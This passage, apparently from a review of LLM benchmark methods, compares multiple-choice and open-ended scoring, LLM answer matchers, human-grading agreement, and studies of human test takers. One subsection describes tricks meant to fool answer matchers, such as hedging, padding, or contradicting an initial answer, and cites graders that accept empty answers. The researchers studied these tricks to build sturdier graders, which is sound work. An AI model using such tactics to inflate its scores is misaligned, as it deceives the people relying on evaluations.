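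The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice because the matchers and the judge graded the same written answers as the program did, while the model had to answer each problem again in the multiple-choice tests. A second open-ended attempt would also have differed from the first on some problems, so the options explain only part of the shortfall.

### Comparing matchers with human graders

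No program can establish the true grade for answers in ordinary language, so Chandak and colleagues graded some by hand. They had DeepSeek v3 rate how well each MMLU-Pro question would work without its options, and kept the roughly 5,500 that scored at least 8 out of 10. From these they drew 800 questions, balanced across subjects, and gave 200 each to GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so all four models answered every one, giving 792 answers.

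Two members of the team graded each set independently. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each answer matched the reference, whether the question was specific enough to answer without options, and whether it had only one correct answer. Grading a GPQA-Diamond question and its four answers took about five minutes. The team kept only the questions that both graders considered specific and limited to one correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

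On these questions, DeepSeek v3 and Llama 4 Scout, when given the reference answer, agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, came close. Judges without a reference did worse, including OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, and multiple choice did worse still. More than 80% of the errors DeepSeek v3 and o4-mini made as judges came from marking wrong answers correct.

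The human graders also relied on the reference answers, because few people could judge questions in so many fields without them. The study shows that matchers can compare two answers as well as people can, but it doesn't test whether the references are correct. If a reference is wrong, a judge that accepts the correct answer is counted as too lenient. Such cases probably explain only a small part of the judges' poor results, since the judges did worse on GPQA-Diamond too, and its questions were chosen for their reliable reference answers.

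Chandak's team thinks answer matching became reliable only recently. Llama 2 7B, released in July 2023, already agreed with the human graders at least as well as multiple choice did, but multiple choice's agreement was weak, and older models were poor matchers.

### Rankings and costs

A test that measures ability poorly can still rank models correctly. To see whether multiple choice does, Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models by multiple choice and by answer matching, using the questions that had passed the human check. Several models changed rank by a statistically significant amount. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's output fell considerably under answer matching. On GPQA-Diamond, WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell. Small commercial models such as GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise, perhaps because their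 makers tune them for conversation.

Smaller moves could easily be due to chance, because on 126 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Using DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B as the matcher produced nearly the same rankings, with no significant differences between them. The team also saw no sign that matchers favoured their own answers.

Answer matching needs an extra model, but testing the 17 models with DeepSeek v3 as the matcher cost about the same as multiple choice, and using Llama 4 Scout could cost less. Most of the cost comes from generating the tested models' responses, and every model wrote more when given answer options.

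One MMLU-Pro question shows why. It asks for the total change in entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The reference answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Without options, Gemma 3 27B calculated the change for the gas alone, answered 2.89 joules per kelvin and stopped. With options, it got nearly the same result, did not find it among the ten choices and picked the closest, 3.2. On other questions, models start again or examine the options one by one.

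This saving depends on letting the model reason before it answers. If the model must answer with just a letter, multiple choice is much cheaper. The comparison also leaves out the work of checking which questions still make sense without their answer options.

### Questions that need their options

About half of the questions in two common benchmarks don't work without their answer options. Liu and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and 900 from MMMU by whether they would work as open-ended questions. The model classified 48.9% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 44.1% of the MMMU questions as suitable. When the team checked a sample by hand, the false positive and false negative rates were both 4% for MMLU-Pro and both 2% for MMMU.

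Some of the rejected questions refer to the options directly, such as one that defines three pieces of text in a program and asks "which is true?" Others are unfinished sentences. The options for "Ammonia is" include "an elementary substance" and "a compound", but without them "a gas" would be just as correct as "a compound". Other questions ask for an opinion or have several good answers. One asks what Seurat was aiming at in his "Divisionist" paintings. A well-informed reader might mention scientific theories of colour or the Classical structure he brought to Impressionism, which are both among the options, though only one can be marked correct.

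The share of MMLU-Pro questions that work in open-ended form may be well below half. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, 5,500 of about 12,000 questions passed the model's filter, and people then accepted 493 of the 800 they examined. At that rate, about 3,400 of the 5,500 would be accepted, or 28% of the benchmark. That figure could be too low, because the filter used a strict threshold and the sample gave extra weight to subjects whose questions often fail.

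The surviving questions lean towards science and mathematics, where an answer is often a single number, while law, psychology and history lost many questions. An open-ended version made by deleting options therefore tests a different mix of subjects as well as a different skill, and a model that is good at calculation may rise in the ranking just because the mix changed. A benchmark maker can correct for this by giving each subject its original weight, but only if enough questions survive in each subject.

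It is easier to write suitable questions from the start. SimpleQA (a test of short factual answers) and BrowseComp (a test of finding information on the web) asked their writers for questions with one indisputable short answer that wouldn't change over time.

### Rewriting questions to keep them

Liu and colleagues tried to save more of the existing questions by rewriting them. Their method, ReVeL (Rewrite and Verify by LLM), first uses simple rules to find questions with numerical answers. A language model then sorts the rest into three other types and rewrites each question to suit its type.

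| Type | Original question | Rewritten question | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | What are this refrigeration cycle's efficiency and power? | The same, with instructions to give two numbers separated by a comma, the power in kilowatts | 4.87, 30.8 |
| Keyword | Who made the vehicle in the picture? | The same, without options | BMW, Bayerische Motoren Werke or BMW AG |
| True-or-false statements | Which option describes what this car is doing? | Is each of these five statements about the car true or false? | True, false, false, false, false |
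| Open answer | "Goya created this work while" | What professional position did Goya hold when he created this work? | Working as the court painter to the king of Spain |

A program can grade the first three types by fixed rules, so only open answers need a matcher. In the four benchmarks that Liu's team converted, between 4% and 28% of the questions had open answers.

On a test of 600 answers, ReVeL's mixture gave the right verdict 98.5% of the time, compared with 97.3% for a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, grading every answer. ReVeL also passed fewer wrong answers, with a false positive rate of 0.3% against 2.0%. The difference in accuracy is about seven answers, and on MMMU the language model did slightly better (97.3% against 96.0%). The stronger argument for ReVeL is that it grades about as well with far fewer calls to a language model.

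Its remaining errors came mostly from answers that can be written in many ways. For example, a model may write a range of numbers with a dash, a tilde, the word "to" or the word "between". Nobody can list every variant in advance, but a language model would recognise most of them.

Rewriting can also reveal part of the answer. The original Goya question has options about exile in England and studying in Rome. The new version specifies a professional position, which rules out both. The hint is small, but a model that has learned only that Goya painted for the Spanish court no longer has to work out what kind of fact is required.

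True-or-false questions keep all the options, so they aren't open-ended. They make guessing harder, since a model guessing at random gets all five statements right 1 time in 32, compared with 1 in 5 for an ordinary five-option question. They also stop a model from relying on the fact that exactly one option is correct. But the model still only has to verify answers that somebody else wrote, and on MATH this kind of scoring agreed poorly with whether the model could produce the answer. In EMMA, a benchmark of physics and chemistry questions with images, 50.3% of the rewritten questions are of this type, so a score on that version only partly measures open-ended ability.

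The format also adds its own bias, because models accept too many statements as true when they can't compare them with other options. On questions from MMMU-Pro, most wrong responses marked more than one statement as true, including 72% of GPT-5's and 86% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's.

### Hard matches and faulty references

Matching gets harder as the answers get more complicated. *Omni-MATH* (2024) introduced a benchmark of olympiad problems and Omni-Judge, a small matcher built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When Omni-Judge and GPT-4o graded the same answers, they ranked the models of the time in the same order.

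Omni-Judge's weaknesses became clear when it graded newer models. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) cleaned up the benchmark and had both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini grade five models on 4,181 problems. The two graders ranked the models differently, and Gemini 3 Pro came first only when GPT-5 mini was the grader. Their scores differed most on the hardest problems, where Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and another almost 4 points higher.

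The two matchers disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, about 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the examined cases where the benchmark itself was not at fault, usually because it treated equal expressions as different. In one case the reference was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 had simplified this to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. For n = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 rounded up is also 7. Omni-Judge rejected the answer because it involved rounding and the reference didn't. To grade it, the mathematicians had to prove that the two expressions were equal for every n.

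In 11 of the 100 disagreements, the reference was wrong or incomplete. One problem is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists four pairs, the largest being 3 and 1. But 9 and 2 also work, since m² + n² is 85 and mn − 1 is 17, and 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every pair. GPT-5 mini marked this answer wrong because it was instructed to treat the reference as correct, while Omni-Judge accepted it.

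A matcher can also fail by relying on its own knowledge over the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as matchers after replacing correct references with wrong ones. The models were instructed to grade by the reference, so they should have passed answers that matched it even though both were false, but many didn't. On a set of science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy as a matcher fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Larger models weren't consistently better, and neither examples nor more detailed instructions solved the problem.

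Reasoning before the verdict seemed to help. On the same test, Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but the version that reasons first fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. GPT-5 fell slightly, from 97.6% to 95.3%. The test was much harsher than normal grading, since a random swap can make a person's name the reference for a question about chemistry. Most models did better when the swapped references were plausible.

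In an ordinary benchmark, nearly all the references are right, so they will seldom conflict with what the matcher learned in training. When they do, ignoring the reference sometimes gives the fairer grade, as it did for the pairs of numbers. But the tested model and the matcher may have learned the same error, and a matcher that ignores the reference will then pass a wrong answer. It seems better to have the matcher grade strictly by the reference and flag any conflicts for a person to review. This matters more for facts that change over time, because an up-to-date reference may contradict what the matcher learned.

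When a question is ambiguous, even a good matcher can fail to follow the reference answer. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the matcher, and a hand check of 30 of its verdicts found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" and the reference answer concerned the 2003 film. The tested model replied that the boy and girl have no names, which is sensible under the more obvious reading, and the matcher marked it correct. One error in 30 is encouraging, but the sample is so small that the true error rate could be above 10%.

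### Vague answers and attempts to fool the matcher

A model that can't identify the right answer could list several possibilities and be marked correct if the matcher finds the right one among them. The matching rule used by Chandak and colleagues may encourage this, because it allows a response to include extra answers if they are correct but instructs the matcher not to check whether they are. Their study didn't test strategies like this.

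Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tried three of these tricks on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. They told models to pad their answers, to be vague and mention several possibilities when unsure, or to put the correct answer first and contradict it later. For the last trick, the models could see the options. Four matchers graded the answers.

The tricks usually lowered the scores. When one model was asked how the light from a lithium ion compares with that from hydrogen, it normally answered that its wavelengths are one-ninth as long. When told to hedge, it wrote that they are shorter, "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number". A generous reader could square lithium's atomic number, 3, to get the factor of nine, but the model had replaced a definite answer with a vague one.

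Asking the matcher for a yes or no worked better than asking for a score between 0 and 1. With yes-or-no grading on GPQA-Diamond, hedging turned a failing answer into a passing one on at most 9.4% of questions, depending on the models involved. With scores, it raised the grade on between 13% and 49% of questions. These figures aren't directly comparable, because with scores even a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 counts as a success. But a benchmark that adds up partial scores would reward such small rises.

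The choice of matcher mattered more than most of the tricks. Gemma 2 2B gave much higher scores than the other matchers on GPQA-Diamond and sometimes passed every answer in a group of questions. Small Qwen models worked well as matchers, but not all small models do, so a benchmark maker should compare a new matcher's grades with some human grades before relying on it.

Khatore and colleagues used the same fixed instructions for every question, so we can learn little from their results about a model that has learned what a particular matcher accepts. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that some grading models accept answers with no content even when they can see the reference answer, though retraining them largely fixes this. As a safeguard, Chandak's team suggests publishing a multiple-choice score alongside the matched score. If a model does well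 only when a language model grades it, someone should read its answers.

### Tasks with no short reference

Answer matching works best when all the correct answers mean the same thing. If a question has several different correct answers, the benchmark maker has to list them all, or the matcher will reject some. In the commonsense question about Ash, who retook a failed test, a matcher with the reference "accomplished" would probably reject "relieved", although both are sensible.

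Ballon and colleagues found many tasks in Omni-MATH that couldn't be graded against a short reference. 115 problems asked for a proof, and the reference was often just a phrase such as "Yes, proven". GPT-5 wrote a proof for one of these and failed because its final line didn't match the reference. Another 54 problems asked for an estimate, with points for getting close. One of GPT-5's estimates deserved 18.44 out of 20 points under the problem's rules but got zero because it didn't equal the exact value. When a problem was missing a picture, models lost the point for saying they needed to see it.

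To grade a proof, a language model has to read the argument itself, and its verdicts are less reliable than a matcher's. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) passed a proof only if three model judges all accepted it. On 1,000 proofs, this rule disagreed with the human grader 121 times, passing 45 that the human had failed and failing 76 that the human had passed. Some of these disagreements were about how serious a flaw was. The human had given 32 of the 45 a grade of 4 or 5 out of 7, but the judges could choose only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to grade a decent proof with a gap either higher or lower than the human did.

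Students' work may be harder for models to grade than proofs by other models. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports that model judges' marks were much further from the official marks than those of human graders using the same marking scheme. Among the errors the researchers examined, the most common was giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't in the student's work.

For code, tests can replace a reference answer, but they can also give wrong results. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) cites studies in which weak tests accepted faulty software fixes and others in which tests often rejected good ones. It also cites an audit that found flawed checks in seven of the ten AI agent benchmarks it examined.

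Summaries, translations and advice can't be checked against a short reference answer or by running a test, so judges usually compare two responses and pick the better one. Adding more judges may not help much if they all make the same mistakes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three model judges all disagreed with a human user's choice in 15.8% of comparisons. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened in only 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, but each comparison had only one human vote, and three good judges would all have disagreed with a user who had an unusual preference.

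## Comparing multiple-choice and open-ended scores

A benchmark maker who can grade free answers can measure how much the options add to a model's score. Researchers do this with a paired design, in which the same model answers the same questions with and without options, and the answer key stays the same. Comparing an open-ended benchmark with a different multiple-choice one can't isolate the effect of the options, because the two also differ in subject and difficulty.

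### Measuring what the options add

If the tester hides the options for the question about the cyclist whose average speed for the whole trip is 12 km/h, the model has to calculate the speed. If the tester shows the options with the question, the model can also check each speed against the distances or discard those that look wrong. In a third version, the tester shows the question alone, lets the model reason, and only then reveals the options. The model must then name a letter without reasoning about them.

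Raman and colleagues used all three versions. They call the accuracy that a model gains from the options, beyond what blind guessing would give, exploitation. If A_MC is the model's accuracy with k options and A_FT is its accuracy in free text, then

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k.

Suppose a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without them. Then E is (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20, or 20 points. The formula compares the model with one that produces 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random, which would score 70% (60% plus a quarter of 40%). Guessing therefore explains 10 points of the 30-point gap between the two scores, and E is the other 20.

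E includes honest partial knowledge as well as the cheating that the word "exploitation" suggests. If the model can rule out two of the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, it scores 80% and E is 10 points, but ruling them out takes some knowledge of the subject. A model may also catch an arithmetic slip because its result isn't among the options.

E is also limited by how much a model has left to gain. With four options, it can't exceed 30 points for a model that scores 60% in free text, or 15 points for one that scores 80%. A strong model can therefore have a low E just because it already answers most questions correctly without seeing the options.

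Averages can hide a lot of disagreement about individual questions. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) tested five commercial models on questions about long recordings and graded the open answers against a rubric. The open answer earned only partial credit in 39% of cases. In another 21% the model was right in both formats, in 15% it was wrong in both, in 19% it was right only with options, and in 6% it was right only without them. Excluding the partial answers, the models scored 66% with options and 44% without, a gap of 21 points before rounding. The results differed between formats in 41% of the remaining cases, but some of these differences cancelled out in the averages. On one question that asked for a summary, all five models answered correctly in their own words, but four of them then chose a more dramatic distractor over the right answer.

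### Gaps of 30 to 40 points

Raman's team tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and a set of economics problems called STEER-ME. Most models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. OpenAI's o3 could gain at most 22.7 points, because it got 77.3% right without options. Nearly every model gained more than blind guessing would explain.

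Reasoning models generally had the highest E, and the three highest values came from models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. This is partly because E is limited. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so the larger ones did better mainly in free text.

One possible explanation is that a model works out a slightly wrong answer and picks the nearest option, as Gemma 3 did with the entropy question in the previous section. The team checked this on questions that a model got right with options and wrong without them. Picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of these cases for reasoning models. It was much more common for some of the other models, including the two smaller Gemma 3 models, where it accounted for over 80%.

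A model can also use the options by working backwards from them. Suppose a question asks for the whole number x for which x³ + x = 130, and the options are 4, 5, 6 and 7. A model that can't solve the equation can still try each option and find that 5 works, because 125 + 5 = 130. Raman's group had found models doing this in earlier work.

The gap between the two scores depends on when the model sees the options. Raman and colleagues concluded that multiple choice remains a good proxy for free-text performance if the model does all its reasoning before the options appear. The model then can't work backwards from the options or compare them at length.

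The method has two practical problems. Some models worked out the right answer and then named the wrong letter, so the team counted a question as correct if the model got it right at either stage. Most reasoning models also can't answer without reasoning again, which gives them a second chance to use the answer options. Qwen3 was an exception, so the team switched off its reasoning for the final choice and estimated how much it normally gains from seeing the question and options together while it reasons. It gained more than any model without a reasoning mode.

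The gaps in this study may be too large, because the team graded free answers with fixed rules instead of a language model. The rules reject a number with extra digits if those digits are wrong. For example, if the key is 12, they reject 12.04, which a matcher that allows a 1% error would accept. The team also included only questions whose answers its program could grade, so the results mostly concern answers such as numbers and formulas.

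In the 2026 version of the paper, published at the machine learning conference ICML, Raman and colleagues also found that the wrong option a model picks is often misleading about the mistake it made. A tester who wants to know why a model fails should read its open-ended answers.

### Adding options to SimpleQA and removing them from MMLU-Pro

SimpleQA tests short factual answers and normally has no options. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1, with human help, to write five plausible wrong answers for each question, and tested models on both versions. The middle column below shows what each model would have scored by guessing among six options whenever it couldn't produce the answer.

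| Model | Without options | Expected from guessing | With options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3% | 19% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 53% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 58% | 77% |

GPT-4.1 scored 24 points higher on the multiple-choice questions than on the open-ended ones, and guessing explains about 9 of those points. Across the four models, the gain that guessing doesn't explain (E) is between 11 and 20 points. Qwen3-4B could produce almost none of the answers but picked the correct option for a third of the questions, and about half of its gain could be luck. The rest may come from weakly learned facts, since a model that can't produce a date may still give it a higher probability than the other five options.

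The same team removed the options from MMLU-Pro questions that still made sense without them, and the effect was much smaller. GPT-5 mini fell from 87.3% to 85.9%, GPT-4.1 from 81.0% to 78.7%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 71.0% to 61.4%. With ten options, blind guessing on the questions that GPT-5 mini couldn't answer would add 1.4 points, which equals its entire drop. Guessing would also explain almost all of GPT-4.1's drop, but less than half of Llama's.

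On MMMU, which has questions about images, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini scored 10 to 11 points lower without the answer options, and two small open models scored 21 to 23 points lower.

### Why the gaps differ so much

The way a researcher converts the questions can change the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores more than the choice of model does. On the MMLU-Pro questions that needed no rewriting, GPT-4.1 lost 2.3 points and GPT-5 mini lost 1.4. When Liu's team also included the questions that depend on their options, rewriting them with its ReVeL method, the losses rose to 14.1 and 14.9 points. About half of the questions needed no rewriting. If the losses on that half stayed the same, each model must have lost at least 25 points on the other half.

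Stricter scoring probably explains part of the lower scores. ReVeL turned about a fifth of the MMLU-Pro questions into lists of true-or-false statements, and a model has to judge every statement correctly to get the point. If it judges each statement correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all ten statements in a list right only 74% of the time. The same model might have had little trouble picking the best of the ten, so its lower score would reflect a harder task.

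Unclear questions can also widen the gap. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed the options from GPQA-Diamond and had five language models vote on whether each free answer matched the reference. Average accuracy across 11 recent models fell from 66% to 51%, and guessing among four options would explain about 12 of those 15 points. The top score fell from 91% to 77%, and guessing would explain about 6 of those 14 points if the same model led both times. But many GPQA-Diamond questions failed the human check in the answer-matching study, and a model can lose points on those because it can't tell what kind of answer the question requires.

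The same study found 10 of 79 open-ended questions that none of 18 models answered correctly, but almost no such questions when the models saw the options. Guessing alone could produce much of that difference. If 18 models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them miss is 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.6%.

Multiple-choice scores can be much higher than open-ended scores even when the answer keys are correct and the tolerance is wide. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared multiple-choice answers with answers that models computed by writing a program. The researchers accepted any computed result within 20% of the key. After they removed questions with faulty keys, the chance-corrected multiple-choice score was still 12 to 27 points higher than the computed one. Some of that gap may come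 from the programming, because a model that understands the environmental problem can still write code that doesn't run.

These 12 to 27 points aren't on the same scale as E. In the example with 90% and 60%, the chance-corrected multiple-choice score is 87%, so the gap is 27 points, while E is 20. Multiplying a chance-corrected gap by (k − 1)/k converts it into E.

The gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores also varies by language. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked chatbots about the news and used the most favourable of three graders for the open-ended answers. Providing answer options raised each model's average score by between about 11 points (Gemini 3 Pro) and 21 points (GPT-4o mini), but GPT-5's score on Arabic questions rose by 32 points. A correction based on English results would therefore have left GPT-5's Arabic score too high.

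### Equal level, equal ranking and equal trend

People who call multiple choice a good proxy for an open-ended test may mean that it gives about the same percentage (equal level), that it puts models in the same order (equal ranking), or that both scores rise and fall together as a model changes (equal trend). If three models score 90%, 80% and 70% with answer options and 60%, 45% and 30% without them, the rankings are equal but the levels differ by 30 to 40 percentage points.

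The gaps above show that multiple-choice and open-ended scores often differ. Model rankings change less, but some models in the previous section changed places when answer matching replaced multiple choice. Even when the order stays the same, the size of a model's lead can change. On MMMU, GPT-5 led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 9.6 points with options and by only 1.8 on Liu's open-ended version.

Hiding the answer options can also widen the gap between models' scores. When *From Small to Large* hid the options of 2,576 medical questions, all 12 models scored about 24 to 40 points lower. The gap between large and small models was wider without options, so multiple choice had understated it.

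Multiple choice may not rank models that all score near the top of the scale. *EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) tested 12 models on 871 art-history questions from Italian school exercises and American exams. Five models scored between 94.3% and 96.5% on ordinary multiple choice, too close to separate, but their averages over seven question formats ranged from 64.8% to 82.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 got 94.6% on multiple choice but 23.9% when it had to fill in blanks without a list of words.

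EduArt uses different questions for each format, however, so it isn't a paired comparison. After the researchers adjusted for language, images and model, blanks with a word list were harder than blanks without one. Showing the possible answers should make a question easier, so the two sets probably differ in other ways. The program that graded the blanks compared text rather than judging meaning, so it may have marked some correct answers wrong.

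### Following a model during training

The strongest case for multiple choice as a proxy comes from training, when developers want to test a model many times. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, converted four open-ended tasks to multiple choice: GSM8K's word problems, TriviaQA's factual questions, SQuAD's questions about a passage, and programming problems in six languages. They tested copies saved during the training of eight base models (models trained only to continue text), which had between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

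The team used likelihood scoring, which treats the option the model is most likely to write after the question as the model's answer, and adjusted for option length. The correlations below are between these scores and scores for answers the models wrote themselves.

| Task | Correlation during training | Correlation of rankings | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.90 | 2 |
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 0.90 | 13 |
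| SQuAD | 0.87 | 0.80 | 6 |
| Programming | 0.86 | 0.70 | 131 |

On average, evaluation was more than 35 times faster, but programming accounts for most of that. Writing programs took the models nearly two hours per test, and scoring ready-made ones took under a minute. On GSM8K the time only halved. The saving is possible because the models never write any working. (It disappears when models reason before answering, as they did in the answer-matching study.)

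This result is compatible with the one in the previous section, where likelihood scoring did very badly on hard mathematics problems. A method can be wrong about which questions a model can answer and still show that the model has improved, as long as the method's errors don't change much from one saved copy of the model to the next.

Scores on two benchmarks can also move together during training but rank models differently. The team tried BoolQ, a separate set of yes-or-no questions, as a substitute for SQuAD. As a model trained, its BoolQ and SQuAD scores had an average correlation of 0.79. But the correlation between the two benchmarks' rankings of the models was −0.30, so BoolQ was useless for choosing between models.

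Hangya and colleagues had a language model write plausible wrong options for some tasks, and also made a version that used answers from other questions as the wrong options. In that version, a question asking for a European country might offer "Norway", "Chicago Bears" and "Ballet". Surprisingly, scores on both versions tracked training progress about equally well. Borrowed answers worked better for the smallest models and plausible options for the larger ones, perhaps because weak models still make mistakes unrelated to the question.

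Some wrong options are necessary, though. The team also tried a simpler method that measures only how likely the model is to write the key. On TriviaQA, this likelihood had a correlation of −0.58 with the quality of the model's own answers, so the key tended to become less likely as the answers improved. The correlation was 0.19 on SQuAD and −0.19 on programming. Without distractors, the method can't detect whether wrong answers have become less likely too. The correlation was high only on GSM8K (0.81), where the scored text included the working. When the researchers scored only the final number, it fell to 0.13.

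This evidence is limited because most scores rise as a model trains, so two tests can correlate highly even if they measure rather different things. Scores on the multiple-choice version of GSM8K improved quickly at first and then levelled off, so they did not show a sudden later rise in the models' ability to solve the problems without answer options. The rankings are also based on very few models, so a correlation as strong as SQuAD's 0.80 would appear by chance about one time in ten.

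Hangya and colleagues recommend running the open-ended test occasionally. They predicted a model's new open-ended score from its new multiple-choice score and its three previous results in both formats. The predictions were off by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, depending on the task.

Multiple-choice scores can also understate the harm done when developers change a model after training. Pruning, for example, removes some of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it needs less computing power. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and tested it in nine languages. Its multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 86.8%, while its open-ended accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. In Swahili, the open-ended score fell by 21.3 points. Of the Swahili questions that the model had answered correctly in both formats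 before pruning, it now answered 39% correctly with options but not without them.

The knowledge was often still there. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned one answered "the 15th century", though it still picked 1427 from a list. In cases like this, the first piece of the correct answer usually ranked third or fourth among the words the model was considering. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the loss in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5 on the questions the team retested. The multiple-choice score was a fair sign of what the model had retained, but not of what a user would get by asking. (The new answer about the Azores is also vague rather than false, so strict grading may have made the damage look worse.)

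Wen's team also had the unpruned model write an answer after seeing a list of candidates. Accuracy was 46.9% with no list and 75.8% with a list that included the correct answer. It fell to 42.2% when the list contained only the three distractors, and to 32.1% when it contained unrelated answers. The model therefore gained from seeing the correct answer, and hints about the answer's expected form didn't help.

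### People who take both versions

Education researchers have compared the two formats for decades and mostly found that they rank people similarly. The medical education review *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place* cites a meta-analysis by Rodriguez, who found an average correlation of 0.92 across 21 studies that used the same question stems in both formats, and 0.85 across 35 studies that used different stems. The review presents such results as evidence that the formats largely measure the same thing. It also cites a study in which multiple-choice questions measured clinical competence more efficiently and reliably than written problems about managing patients.

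The effect of format seems to depend somewhat on the subject. *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) gave 199 eighth-grade pupils mathematics and verbal questions in three formats: open answers, ordinary multiple choice, and a version in which pupils marked the options they knew to be wrong. The format had little effect on what the mathematics questions measured, but there was weak evidence that the open verbal questions measured something different. In *A Comparison of Open-Ended and Multiple-Choice Question Formats*, Bridgeman (1993) had people answer mathematics questions from the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test, by entering numbers on a machine-readable grid. The results were broadly similar to those from multiple choice.

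*A Comparison of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Forms of Verbal Aptitude Tests* found that the format did not change the pattern of correlations for antonym or sentence-completion questions. The only systematic difference appeared on an analogies test that asked for several answers, and time pressure may have caused it.

These tasks have short answers, like most of the questions in AI benchmarks. They say much less about essays, proofs or programs.

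A high correlation doesn't mean equal scores. If every student lost exactly 20 points when the answer options were removed, the correlation between the two sets of scores would still be 1. Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*, converted 71 multiple-choice questions from an internal medicine exam to short-answer form and randomly assigned each student one version of a question. The short-answer versions were generally harder. This is stronger evidence than most classroom studies provide, because assignment was random, the students had a good reason to try hard in a real exam, and nobody saw the same question twice.

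When an exam has a pass mark, a change in scores can matter even if the ranking of students barely changes. *Comparative analysis of short answer questions and multiple-choice questions in formative assessment* compared first-year medical students' scores on matched questions in both formats. The students scored higher on multiple choice, and some passed in one format and failed in the other. Questions that were hard in one format tended to be hard in the other, but a question that separated strong students from weak ones in one format didn't necessarily do so in the other.

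Multiple-choice and open-ended scores may not correlate in language models as they do in people. Students who take the same exam have usually followed similar courses, and few have practised on thousands of multiple-choice questions. Training varies much more between models, and a developer can improve a model's multiple-choice score without improving its open answers. Pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters, can also affect one ability more than the other, and this has no obvious parallel among students.

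### Misreading the model's choice

Multiple choice can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model correctly judged how urgently patients needed care 71.7% of the time in free text. It scored only 55.0% when it had to answer with a letter, because it kept choosing B in cases where its written answer matched C, the correct option. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which level of urgency, its multiple-choice score rose to 69.8%. Shuffling made little difference to the larger Gemma model or the Qwen model they tested.

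The scoring program can make mistakes too. One common method ends the prompt with "Answer:" and takes whichever letter from A to D the model gives the highest probability of coming next, without having the model write a reply. That letter may differ from the one the model would have given in a written answer, especially if it would have reasoned first. Other programs let the model write freely and search the text for patterns such as "The answer is C", or have a second language model extract the choice.

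In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with human readers. They collected 1,000 responses to MMLU questions from eight models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, and people recorded which option, if any, each response gave as its answer. The table shows each method's agreement with the human readings, measured by kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last row shows how well people agreed with each other.

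| Method | No instructions about form | Model told to reason first | Model told to use a fixed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first letter | 0.75 | not possible | 0.94 |
| Text patterns | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Extracting model (8 billion parameters) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Another person | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

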